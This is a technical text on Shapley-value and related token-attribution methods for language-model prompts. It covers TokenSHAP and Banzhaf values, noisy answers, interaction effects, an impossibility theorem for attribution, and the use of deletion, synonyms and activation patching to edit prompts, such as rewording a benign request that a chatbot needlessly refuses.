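1. Join neighbouring tokens into words and longer spans until one span covers the text.
2. Split that span into its two branches and divide the score between them, averaging each branch's effect with the other absent and with the other present.
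3. Divide each branch's credit between its own two branches in the same way, averaging over the cases in which the rest of the tree is present or absent.
4. Continue down to single tokens, or until the number of prompts reaches a limit.

While one span is being divided, every other span is either wholly present or wholly absent, which rules out most coalitions. If the tree is balanced, 49 tokens require about 1,800 prompts, and the number grows with the square of the number of tokens. The library's default limit is 500 prompts. If the library reaches that limit before it has finished dividing the tree, it splits the credit of each undivided span equally among its tokens. A run of neighbouring tokens with the same value may therefore mean only that the library reached its limit.

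The library's documentation calls the results Owen values, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who extended the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. Owen values depend on the grouping. For the earlier score that is 1 only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present, a tree that joins $a$ and $b$ first gives $c$ 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If the tree joins $b$ and $c$ first, $a$ gets the 1/2. Neither result has sampling error, so running more prompts won't bring the values closer to the Shapley value of 1/3 for each word. The top word here ranks highest only because of its place in the tree, so anyone who plans to edit the top-ranked words should check them with sampled orders or a different tree.

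### Cheaper approximations

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes another way to use fewer prompts, a sliding window. The method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units while keeping every unit outside the window present. It repeats this, moving the window along by one unit each time, and averages each unit's values over the windows that contained it. The values no longer have to add up to the total, and the method misses interactions between distant words. If the two alarming words from the earlier game never fall into the same window, one is always present when the other is removed, so both get zero.

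| Method | Prompts for 10 units | Prompts for 49 units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 1,024 | 563 trillion | exact Shapley values |
| 1,000 random orders | at most 1,024 | about 48,000 | Shapley values with sampling error |
| Partition, balanced tree | 76 | about 1,800 | Owen values for that tree |
| Sliding window of three units | at most 64 | at most 376 | averages of local Shapley values |
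| Leaving out one unit at a time | 11 | 50 | left-out effects |

Another way to save prompts is to assume that few interactions matter. Among 49 units there are 1,176 possible pairs and 18,424 possible triples, but most of them may have no noticeable interaction. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, look for the important interactions using the scores of a limited number of masked prompts. SPEX uses techniques from signal processing, while ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the scores and extracts the interactions from them. The analyst can then compute the Shapley values without running more prompts, by splitting each interaction equally among its members. To test the assumption, the analyst can use the interactions to predict the scores of masked prompts that were not used in the fit. If the predictions are poor, the Shapley values computed from those interactions will be poor too.

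### What TokenSHAP estimates

A method with SHAP in its name may estimate something other than the Shapley value. In the method of Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, the model answers each masked prompt, and the score is the similarity of that answer to the original one, based on the words they share. The value of a token is the mean score of the prompts that contain it minus the mean score of those that don't. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this a Monte Carlo estimate of the Shapley value. But if the sampling picks every coalition with equal probability, it estimates the Banzhaf value, a different rule from game theory:

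$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Under such sampling, each of the other tokens is present half the time, whether or not token $i$ is. The difference between the two means is therefore the Banzhaf value, the average marginal contribution of $i$ with all coalitions weighted equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every coalition size. The two weightings differ greatly for long prompts, because most coalitions are close to half full. With 49 units, more than 99% of coalitions contain between 14 and 35 units, so the Banzhaf value hardly reflects what a token does in a nearly complete prompt.

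Shapley and Banzhaf values agree if units interact only in pairs, but they differ in the game where the score is 1 only if all three units are present. A unit makes a difference there only when both others are present, which is one case in four, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the three add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The gap widens with larger interactions. Suppose an instruction raises the score by 1 only if all ten of its words are present, while an unrelated word always adds 0.05. The instruction's words have Shapley values of 0.1 each, so they rank above the unrelated word. Their Banzhaf values are 1/512 each, or about 0.002, so they rank below it.

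TokenSHAP also departs from uniform sampling, since it always includes the $n$ prompts that lack exactly one token. If there are no other samples, a token's value is proportional to the effect of leaving it out minus the average of that effect over all tokens. Tokens with a below-average effect then get negative values, even if removing them makes the answer less similar to the original. The printed algorithm would never draw any other samples, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where the larger seems to be meant. This is probably a misprint, as the experiments vary the number of samples. Finally, the algorithm normalises the values, so they don't show whether the prompt's tokens matter a lot or hardly at all.

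Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that random samples improved on the forced ones once they covered at least 40% of all coalitions. This gives little guidance for longer prompts, where covering 40% is infeasible (225 trillion prompts for 49 tokens). Sampling error also depends on the number of samples, not the fraction of coalitions they cover. If the test computed its "true" values as the same difference of means over all coalitions, it also measured closeness to the Banzhaf value.

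TokenSHAP's main test inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and compared the average value of the original words with that of the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their difference should be close to zero. It was instead about half of TokenSHAP's, which suggests either a lot of noise or a flaw in the comparison, such as an effect of the normalisation. Without standard errors, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.033 is real. TokenSHAP may well identify irrelevant words better than chance, but this test is only weak evidence of that and doesn't show that the values are Shapley values.

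### When the answers are random

The methods so far assume that a prompt has one score. If the score comes from a generated answer, it can change each time the model runs. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this, but not always completely. Mohammadi found that Qwen's log-odds for the same prompt could shift by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts were in the same batch. The other three models had a setting that prevented such shifts. If the software stores each score and reuses it, standard errors from sampled orders don't include this variation.

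Naudot and colleagues examined which of Shapley's conditions still hold when a model's answers are random. Efficiency fails if the model generates a new answer each time the calculation needs a coalition's score. The sum of all values both adds and subtracts a score for every coalition between the empty and the complete one, and the two cancel only if they are equal. With new answers, they usually aren't. This adds noise but no bias, because the two scores are equal on average. Storing one score per coalition and reusing it restores efficiency and cuts the number of answers for ten units from 10,240 to 1,024.

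Symmetry and the null player condition hold in both cases, but only in a limited sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a unit gets zero if adding it never changed the observed score. With random answers, a word with no influence will rarely meet that condition, because the answers with and without it differ by chance. It then gets some credit, whether or not the scores are stored. Storing the scores can make the values look more certain than they are, because the values add up perfectly even though another run from scratch would give different ones.

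Most of the noise in a Shapley value comes from a few prompts. Suppose there are ten units, the analyst runs all 1,024 coalitions once, and the scores vary independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Each Shapley value then has a standard error of about $0.22\sigma$, and about 86% of its variance comes from four prompts: the reference, the unit alone, the complete prompt, and the complete prompt without the unit. Across all ten units, these amount to 22 different prompts. Averaging ten answers for each of them takes 198 extra answers and reduces the error to about $0.10\sigma$. The Banzhaf value has an error of only about $0.06\sigma$ with one answer per prompt, because it weights all coalitions equally. If the score is similarity to an original answer, that answer is also a random draw, and repeating only the masked prompts won't show how much it affects the values.

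Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to name a disease from lists of four to ten symptoms, treating each symptom as a unit and allowing some randomness in the answers. They compared each method's values with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. The version with stored scores matched these most consistently, leaving out one symptom at a time gave the most variable agreement, and a window of three symptoms came in between. But the reference values also came from a noisy run, and cosine similarity, the measure of agreement, can hide changes in the ranking that affect which token to edit. For example, values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with values of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, although the top two units have swapped places.

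Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with the noise by measuring it. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, doesn't compute Shapley values. It replaces one word at a time with a close synonym, generates a set of answers to the original and to the changed prompt (40 each by default), and converts all of them to embeddings. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two sets and $\bar d$ is the average distance between their members, the effect of the replacement is the energy distance

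$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y')$$

Subtracting the last two terms removes the variation among answers to the same prompt. A permutation test then shuffles the answers between the two sets 500 times and counts how often chance alone produces an $E$ at least as large as the observed value.

In one example, a model assessed a description of a patient with signs of heart failure. The method ranked the words by effect, but none of the top five effects was statistically significant at the 5% level. Pure noise can also be ranked, and readers couldn't have told the difference from a list of SHAP values without errors. Rauba and colleagues also compared word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from 2023. The correlation between the two models' rankings fluctuated when there were few answers per prompt and stabilised as the number increased. This suggests that rankings from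 a handful of answers are unreliable, although the comparison didn't directly measure how often one model's ranking changes between runs.

A prompt with 60 different words requires 60 significance tests, and at the 5% level about three words would appear significant even if none had any effect. When the method tries several synonyms for a word, it averages their p-values, and the average can't be interpreted as an ordinary p-value. Like other methods that change one word at a time, this one can miss redundant words. The test is more useful as a second step, to check whether the few words SHAP ranks highest have an effect larger than the noise.

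## What a token's value says about removing it

Even an exact Shapley value doesn't determine the effect of removing a unit from the prompt, because the value averages the unit's effect over all coalitions. Two prompts can therefore have the same value for every unit, yet the same deletion can change the model's output differently in each.

### Two games with the same values

In the first section's game, $a$ and $b$ are alarming words, and either one is enough to raise the log-odds of a refusal by 2. Now suppose they are harmless separately and alarming only together, like the names of two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Neither word alone changes the score, but the pair raises it by 2. The phrase $c$ still adds 1 whatever else is present.

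| | Either $a$ or $b$ is enough | Both $a$ and $b$ are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of $a$ alone, or of $b$ alone | 2 | 0 |
| Worth of $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| Worth of $c$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of $a$ and $c$, or of $b$ and $c$ | 3 | 1 |
| Worth of all three | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Loss from removing $a$ | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing $a$ and $c$ | 1 | 3 |

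In the second game, the first of $a$ and $b$ to join adds nothing, and the second adds 2. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 1, as in the first game.

Preventing the refusal requires different deletions in the two games. If both words are necessary, deleting $a$ removes the whole effect of the pair, and deleting $c$ as well brings the score down to that of the reference. If either word is enough, deleting $a$ changes nothing. The sum of the deleted units' values doesn't predict these results. The values of $a$ and $c$ add up to 2, but deleting both lowers the score by 3 when both words are necessary and by 1 when either is enough.

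You can change the effects of deletion in any game without changing any values. If you lower two units' separate contributions by $k/2$ each and raise their joint contribution by $k$, each unit's value stays the same because it gets half of the joint contribution. But removing either unit from the complete prompt now lowers the output by $k/2$ more than before. With $k = 4$, this change turns the first game into the second.

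Units can also cancel each other out. In an invented example from Mohammadi, the log-odds of answering "A" are −1 with neither of two units present, 1 with only one of them and −1 with both. A unit raises the log-odds by 2 if it is added first and lowers them by 2 if it is added second, so both units have a value of zero. Yet deleting either one from the complete prompt raises the probability of "A" from 0.27 to 0.73. A ranking by value would place these units at the bottom, next to words that have no effect.

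### Three numbers for each word

Mohammadi reports two other numbers beside each Shapley value. The alone effect, $v(\{i\})$, is the change in score when only unit $i$ is added to the reference. The left-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is the drop in score when only that unit is removed from the complete prompt. These are the unit's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last, so the Shapley value's average includes both. If units didn't interact, all three numbers would be equal.

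They differ greatly for Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are in log-odds of "A", the cheaper flight, so a negative number means the word makes "B" more likely. An underscore replaces each absent word. The last column converts the left-out effect into the probability of "A" without the word. With the complete prompt, that probability is 0.438.

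| Word | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Probability of "A" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B." | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 | 0.85 |
| "or" | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 | 0.94 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 | 0.89 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

"B." has the largest value of the 49 units mainly because of its effect when few other words are present. The 49 values add up to about −3.4 and the complete prompt scores −0.25, so the reference, a prompt of underscores, must score about 3.1. This means Muse Glimmer answers it with "A" about 96% of the time. Restoring "B." alone makes "B" the more likely answer. In the complete prompt, the answer can depend on much more text, and removing "or" or "2 hours" has a larger effect than removing "B.".

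The word "or" has almost no effect by itself. But removing it, so that the instruction ends in "A _ B.", more than doubles the probability of "A". This may be because the text no longer presents the two letters as alternatives, though the numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

The effect of "\$350" changes sign depending on the rest of the prompt. Among underscores, it pushes the answer slightly towards "B". In the complete prompt, where it is clearly the price of flight B and flight A costs \$200, it pushes the answer towards "A" by 1.50. Its SHAP value is only −0.03 because it averages over many prompts in which the words that give the price meaning are missing. Of the other 48 units, 35 have a larger absolute SHAP value than "\$350", but only six have a larger left-out effect.

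An editor picking three words to test would choose "B.", the label "B:" and "or" if they ranked the words by value, but "or", "2 hours" and "B." if they ranked them by left-out effect. The two rankings differ most on the facts about the flights. Both prices and both travel times are in the top seven by left-out effect, but only "2 hours" is in the top seven by value.

The low share of credit for prices and travel times, 11.2% in this prompt, doesn't mean that the model ignores them. Mohammadi also ran ten versions of the question in which one flight was better on price, travel time or both, and no worse on either. All four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. Much of the credit instead goes to the answer instruction, which received a median of 40.1% over sixteen versions of the question with Muse Glimmer.

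The flight question is not unusual. Mohammadi computed the same three numbers for questions about flights, hotels and smartphones, with sixteen versions of each. For Muse Glimmer and two Gemma models, a word's value and its left-out effect typically had the same sign for 66% to 78% of the words with a measurable effect, depending on the model and product. Chance agreement would be about 50%. Some of the mismatches are words whose values are too small for their sign to be certain. The rank correlation between the value and the left-out effect was 0.47 to 0.62, and between the value and the alone effect it was only 0.10 to 0.51. For the fourth model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the scores were too imprecise to give most words a clear sign. A word's value therefore helps predict the effect of deleting it, but not well enough to replace testing the deletion.

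Values don't transfer well between models either. On the flight questions, the median rank correlation between models' word values ranged from 0.22 to 0.57 across pairs of models. The influential words found on an open model are therefore a weak guide to which words will influence a closed model.

### Interactions explain the gap

The first section described how Štrumbelj and Kononenko assign to each group of units the part of its score that smaller groups inside it don't account for. This part is the group's interaction:

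$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For a single unit, it is the alone effect. For a pair, it is $v(ab) - v(a) - v(b)$, which is −2 if either word is enough and 2 if both are necessary. A negative interaction between two units with positive effects indicates that they are at least partly redundant. All three numbers follow from the interactions:

- the alone effect of $i$ is $I_{\{i\}}$
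- the Shapley value of $i$ is the sum of $I_S / |S|$ over all groups $S$ that contain $i$
- the left-out effect of $i$ is the sum of $I_S$ over the same groups

A token's value differs from the effect of deleting it because of the division by $|S|$. In the earlier example of an instruction that works only if all ten of its words are present, each word gets a tenth of the credit, but removing any one of them eliminates the whole effect.

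This also shows whether a prompt contains interactions among more than two words. If words interacted only in pairs, each word's value would be exactly halfway between its effect alone and its effect when left out. For "B." the halfway point is −3.47, but the value is −1.30. For "\$350" the halfway point is 0.63, but the value is −0.03. These gaps are much larger than the sampling error, so groups of three or more words must be interacting, and a list of pairs couldn't fully explain the answer.

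To check whether two words are redundant in the complete prompt, an analyst can remove each separately and then both together, which takes four prompts including the original. If $a$ and $b$ are redundant, as in the first game, the separate losses are zero and the joint loss is 2. If both are necessary, the separate losses and the joint loss are all 2. Checking every pair of the 49 units would take 1,176 prompts in addition to the 50 for the left-out effects. Checking only the pairs among ten candidate words would reduce the 1,176 to 45.

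#### A sentence with 1% of the credit

A piece of text can receive very little credit and still change the answer considerably. For example, Mohammadi puts customer descriptions, or personas, in the system prompt. Without a persona, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. Adding the persona "You are a consumer" lowered the probability to 0.562, a fall of about 2.1 in log-odds, although the sentence received only about 1% of the absolute credit in the prompt.

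Most of the change appears in the credit given to other words. The prices and travel times received 21.2% of the credit without the persona and 33.5% with it. Mohammadi concludes that a persona changes how the model responds to the flights, and that the persona's own credit understates this change. A longer persona, describing a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices, raised the probability of the cheaper flight to almost 1. It received 12.6% of the credit, and the share given to the prices and travel times rose to 45.8%.

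The fall from 0.915 to 0.562 only approximates a left-out effect, because the game replaces the words of an absent persona with underscores, while the 0.915 comes from a prompt with no system message. Still, someone who looks for the cause of an unexpected answer among the highest values could easily overlook a sentence like this, even though running the model twice is enough to reveal its effect.

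Inserting "only" before the \$200 price to emphasise it raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight by 0.38. But in the word-level game for the new prompt, "only" received a value of just 0.07, and the value of the price fell from 0.19 to 0.07. These values don't give an exact breakdown of the 0.38, because the new game's reference has one more underscore than the original's.

#### Interactions that change with the format

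Interactions can also depend on formatting unrelated to the question. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, using 50 open models, mostly released between 2023 and 2025. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and treated the words of the question and its options as units. They kept the surrounding template, with words such as "Answers:", fixed in every coalition. They then recomputed the interactions with templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

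In one example, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from "B", which is correct, to "A". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which supported the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Only 3% to 7% kept their sign and stayed between half and twice their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions were unstable, but their changes cancelled out in the complete prompt.

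The interactions and the masked prompts' scores can each be calculated from the other, so if the interactions have changed, the model must respond differently to at least some masked prompts. Two words that are redundant under one template may both be necessary under another, even if the model gives the same answer to the complete prompt under both. An analyst who finds redundant words in a test template should repeat the check in the template users will see before planning an edit.

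Qin and colleagues also summarise the instability in one number per model. For every interaction that is strong under at least one of two templates, they divide the change by the average size of the interaction under the two, then average the results. An interaction that reverses its sign contributes 2, the maximum. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the most stable one was closer to the maximum than to zero. The scores are high partly because the measure uses relative changes. An interaction that falls from just above 0.1, the threshold for a strong interaction, to 0.01 contributes more than 1.6, although the absolute change is small.

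Comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores. Scores were generally lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models, for larger models than for smaller ones, and for models that use all their parameters on every token than for those that use only some. Adding a worked example to the prompt also lowered the score, and the first example usually helped most. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, while interactions among more than two thirds of the words remained unstable. The same pattern appeared with open-ended tasks and paraphrased instructions.

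Qin and colleagues treat interactions as the patterns a model uses to reach its answer, partly because the interactions exactly reproduce the score of every masked prompt. This is weak evidence, because the formula would reproduce any set of scores, including random ones. Their better evidence is that the strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions nearly reproduce all the scores, which would not happen if the scores were random. Part of the instability in large groups also has a simpler explanation. Calculating the interaction of a group of ten words involves adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so small independent shifts in those scores would produce a shift about 32 times as large in the interaction.

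### An impossibility theorem

Examples like these show that a value can mislead, but not whether a better way of interpreting the values would avoid the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the values is reliable for a broad class of models.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method divides the whole difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline among the inputs, which is the efficiency condition from the first section. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the same attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model.

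Suppose that a user wants to know how the output reacts when one input moves a little from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output stays constant or that it rises, and has to choose between them by looking only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every decision rule that uses only complete and linear attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

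$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip reaches 1, with 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The first assumption is that the input can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the current input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

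The proof exploits the distance between the current input and the baseline. Take a model with one input whose current value is 1, and let the baseline be the single value 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider four models with $f(1) = 1$:

| Model near the current input | $f(0)$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| Rises steeply | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 |
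| Rises steeply | 1 | 0 |

The attribution depends on what the model does at 0, which is far from the values the user wants to know about. The model may therefore react steeply to changes near those values when the attribution is 0, or not react at all when it is 1. Linearity extends this result to models with many inputs, because the class of models includes those that ignore all inputs but one. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the current input and any attribution, some model has both.

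They give a medical example of the inference that the theorem rules out. A study of cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. By the same reasoning, we would have wrongly concluded that the price of \$350 had no effect in the flight question.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The result is about what SHAP can guarantee, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is as bad as guessing for a particular trained model. Training may produce models that behave much better than the worst case. If the model is linear, for instance, attributions give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. In a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution didn't match the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

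They also trained small neural networks on five datasets of tables and three of images. They then used several attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the current input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. These experiments are from 2022 and didn't include language models.

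Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous inputs, but say the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A unit that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deletion. It is closer to covering replacement, since a word has thousands of possible substitutes. A SHAP value computed by replacing a word with underscores doesn't guarantee how the model would respond to a synonym.

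For deletion, the two games from the start of this section are a small counterpart to the theorem. The values 1, 1 and 1 alone don't determine whether removing $a$ will lower the score by 0 or by 2. Mohammadi's results suggest that real prompts are less extreme, since tokens' values correlate with the effects of leaving them out. But Mohammadi observed this correlation in a few models on short questions, so an analyst can't assume it holds for a new prompt without testing some deletions.

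The theorem also leaves open the option of running the model on the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation can detect sensitivity as reliably as the user wants, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. If a change of at most 0.05 in one input could move the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the input, five random evaluations find the effect with a probability of at least 92%. For ten inputs that change together, the number of evaluations rises to roughly 20,000. A single deletion requires no search, because one run without the token gives the exact effect of leaving it out, if the score comes directly from the model's probabilities.

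### What the values are good for

Mohammadi defends the Shapley value as serving a different purpose, which is to divide a total among the words. Single deletions can't do that because their effects don't add up to the total. In the first game, the effects of deleting $a$, $b$ and $c$ individually are 0, 0 and 1, which is 2 points short of the total of 3. In the second game they are 2, 2 and 1, which is 2 points too many.

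This reply is sound, but it means the values can support a claim such as "the instruction received more credit than the prices", but not the claim that removing the instruction would change the answer more. Mohammadi accepts the limitation and recommends publishing each unit's effect alone and its effect when left out beside its value. With sampled orders, this requires no extra model runs. In 1,000 orders of 49 units, each unit comes first about 20 times and last about 20 times, so the model has almost certainly already run on the necessary prompts.

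Shapley values also help to find redundant words, which single deletions miss. In the first game, the equal values are a reason to try deleting $a$ and $b$ together. The alone effect can miss redundant words too. Suppose that a prompt contains three alarming words and the model refuses if at least two of them are present. Adding any one of them to the reference does nothing, and neither does removing any one from the complete prompt, but each has a Shapley value of 1/3 of the total.

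The three numbers are most useful in combination, because the differences between them suggest what to test next.

| Pattern | Likely reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three are similar | The unit has about the same effect whatever else is present | $c$ in both games |
| Large alone effect, small left-out effect | Other units in the prompt can produce the same effect | $a$ when either word is enough |
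| Small alone effect, large left-out effect | The unit works only together with others | "or" and "2 hours" |
| Alone and left-out effects with opposite signs | The unit's effect reverses with its context, so its value may be close to zero | "$350" |
| Clear value, but both direct effects near zero | The unit matters only when some of the others are missing | Three alarming words of which two are enough |

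These interpretations are hypotheses, because different games can produce the same three numbers. A small left-out effect may mean that one other word is redundant with the unit or that five are, and only removing words in groups can distinguish these cases.

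## Masking, replacing and patching the chosen tokens

Suppose that a chatbot refuses to answer "How do I kill a hung process on my server?", and that SHAP gives "kill" the most credit for the refusal. Getting from this ranking to a prompt that works takes several steps:

1. State the target behaviour in a form that can fail, such as "the model answers in at least nine runs out of ten". Choose an output score that follows it, here the log-odds of a refusal against an answer.
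2. Pick the candidate tokens. Units with positive values raise this score on average, while a ranking by absolute size would mix in words that make a refusal less likely. Add any words with a large positive left-out effect, since their values may understate what removing them does.
3. Choose the edit, for example replacing "kill" with "stop".
4. Apply it to the complete prompt, leaving the chat template and all other text alone.
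5. Compute the output score for the original and the edited prompt.
6. Generate several full answers to both prompts and read them.
7. Try the same edit on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in choosing it.
8. If the edit will apply to more than one request, test the model on tasks that the edit should not affect.

Step 6 is necessary because the score and the answers can disagree, for example if the score covers only one wording of a refusal and the model now refuses in different words. The original prompt also needs fresh runs, because people usually repair prompts that have just produced bad answers. When answers vary randomly, some of those prompts did badly by chance and would look better on a second run without any edit.

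The last two steps are necessary for a general rule, such as always writing "stop" instead of "kill", but someone fixing a single question can skip them once the answers are good. A change to a system prompt affects every conversation, so deleting a clause that causes needless refusals may also prevent refusals that the operator wants.

### Removing tokens together or one at a time

If one edit isn't enough, an editor can remove the top $k$ tokens together, or remove one, recompute the values and then choose the next. In the earlier game, either of two alarming words, $a$ and $b$, raises the refusal score by 2, and a phrase $c$ adds 1. All three have a value of 1. An editor who removes two of them at random has a one in three chance of picking $a$ and $b$, which lowers the score from 3 to 1. Removing either of the other pairs lowers it only to 2.

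Recomputing the values after the first removal raises the editor's chance of success to two in three. Once $a$ is gone, $b$ has a value of 2 and $c$ still has 1, so the editor removes $b$ next and succeeds. Starting with $b$ also works. Starting with $c$ still fails, because the score is then 2 and removing one more word leaves it at 2.

The amount of extra computation depends on the edit. If the editor masks the token the same way the attribution did, the new game is part of the old one. Exact values can then be computed without new prompts, and sampled orders can reuse about half of their scores, because on average half of the coalitions in an order form before the masked token joins. If the editor replaces the token with a synonym, none of the old scores apply.

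A version that takes less compute recomputes only the left-out effects after each removal. For the 49 units of the flight question, choosing three words this way takes at most 144 masked prompts. But in the game above, it would choose $c$ first, and then neither $a$ nor $b$ would have any effect.

Removing one token at a time also lets the editor test the prompt after every step and stop as soon as it meets the target. Removing five tokens at once may work too, but four of the removals may have been unnecessary, and each one damages the text a little more.

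### What each edit changes

| Edit | Result | What else changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "How do I a hung process" | Later tokens move forward and the neighbouring words meet | Text only |
| Placeholder | "How do I _ a hung process" | The prompt gains a symbol with effects of its own | Text only |
| Neutral synonym | "How do I stop a hung process" | Tone and associations, but not the request | Text only |
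| Counterfactual word | "How do I inspect a hung process" | The request itself | Text only |
| Scaled-down embedding | "kill" stays, with a weaker input signal | The model receives a vector that matches no real token | The model's internals |
| Attention mask | "kill" stays, but other tokens can't draw on it | The sequence has a gap | The model's internals |

Deletion, placeholders and attention masks are mostly useful for testing, because they rarely produce prompts that anyone would want to use, although deletion can when the sentence doesn't need the word, as with many adjectives. For this reason, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) separates finding what caused an output from deciding what to do about it. It masks words with underscores to find the cause, and tries synonyms and paraphrases for the second problem.

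Comparing a mask with a synonym can also help diagnose why the model refuses. If masking "kill" ends the refusal and replacing it with "stop" does too, the model was probably reacting to the word itself. If masking works but "stop", "end" and "terminate" all leave the refusal in place, the model is more likely reacting to the meaning, and more synonyms won't help. Trying several synonyms is better than relying on one, which is weak evidence because it brings its own associations.

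Replacing a word with a counterfactual one changes a fact in the prompt, so it is the right edit for testing whether the model uses that fact. For example, replacing \$200 with \$350 in the flight question tests the influence of the price while keeping a price in the sentence. This edit can't serve as a repair, because the user would get an answer to a different question.

The analyst can scale down a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. In principle this shows how the output changes as the token's signal weakens. But many current models normalise each vector to a standard length before every layer, so the first layer receives almost the same input at half strength as at full strength. The scaling then has an effect only through the unnormalised copy that the model carries forward. The output may therefore barely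 change until the factor is close to zero, and this lack of change is poor evidence of how much influence the word has.

An attention mask has to cover every layer. If it starts at a later layer, other tokens have already picked up information about the masked word, and the mask doesn't remove that information.

### Prompt patches and activation patching

Patching has two meanings in work on language models. A prompt patch changes the text. Suppose an operator rewrites a system prompt and refusals become more frequent. To find the cause, the operator can

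1. line up the old and the new version clause by clause
2. copy one old clause into the new version
3. run the model on the result and compute the refusal score
4. put the new clause back and repeat with the next one.

If changing a clause in the new system prompt lowers the score, that clause may be the cause. The reverse test is to put the clause's new wording into the old system prompt, which should raise the score if the clause is responsible.

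Activation patching changes the model's internal state. While processing a prompt, a model computes a set of numbers for every token at every layer, called activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Choose which activations to copy, for example the output of one layer at the position of the landmark's name.
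2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite its activations at the same place with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the two names take up the same number of tokens, swapping them in the prompt is the same as activation patching at the input embeddings. Patching at later layers shows where the information has gone. If patching the name's position has a large effect at layer 5 and none at layer 20, the model has moved the information about the landmark to other positions by then. Token-level SHAP can't show this, because it varies only the input.

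The positions in the two prompts have to correspond. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the contrasting prompt by symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers during training, handles texts of unequal length by copying only the positions that both have. This prevents an error message, but once one text has used more tokens than the other, the same position may hold unrelated words in each.

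Patching can run in two directions. Noising copies activations from the contrasting prompt into a run that shows the behaviour, to see what breaks it. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run on the contrasting prompt, to see what restores it. Noising corresponds to the left-out effect and denoising to the alone effect, and they share the same limitations. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising one component at a time misses redundant components, and denoising misses components that work only together.

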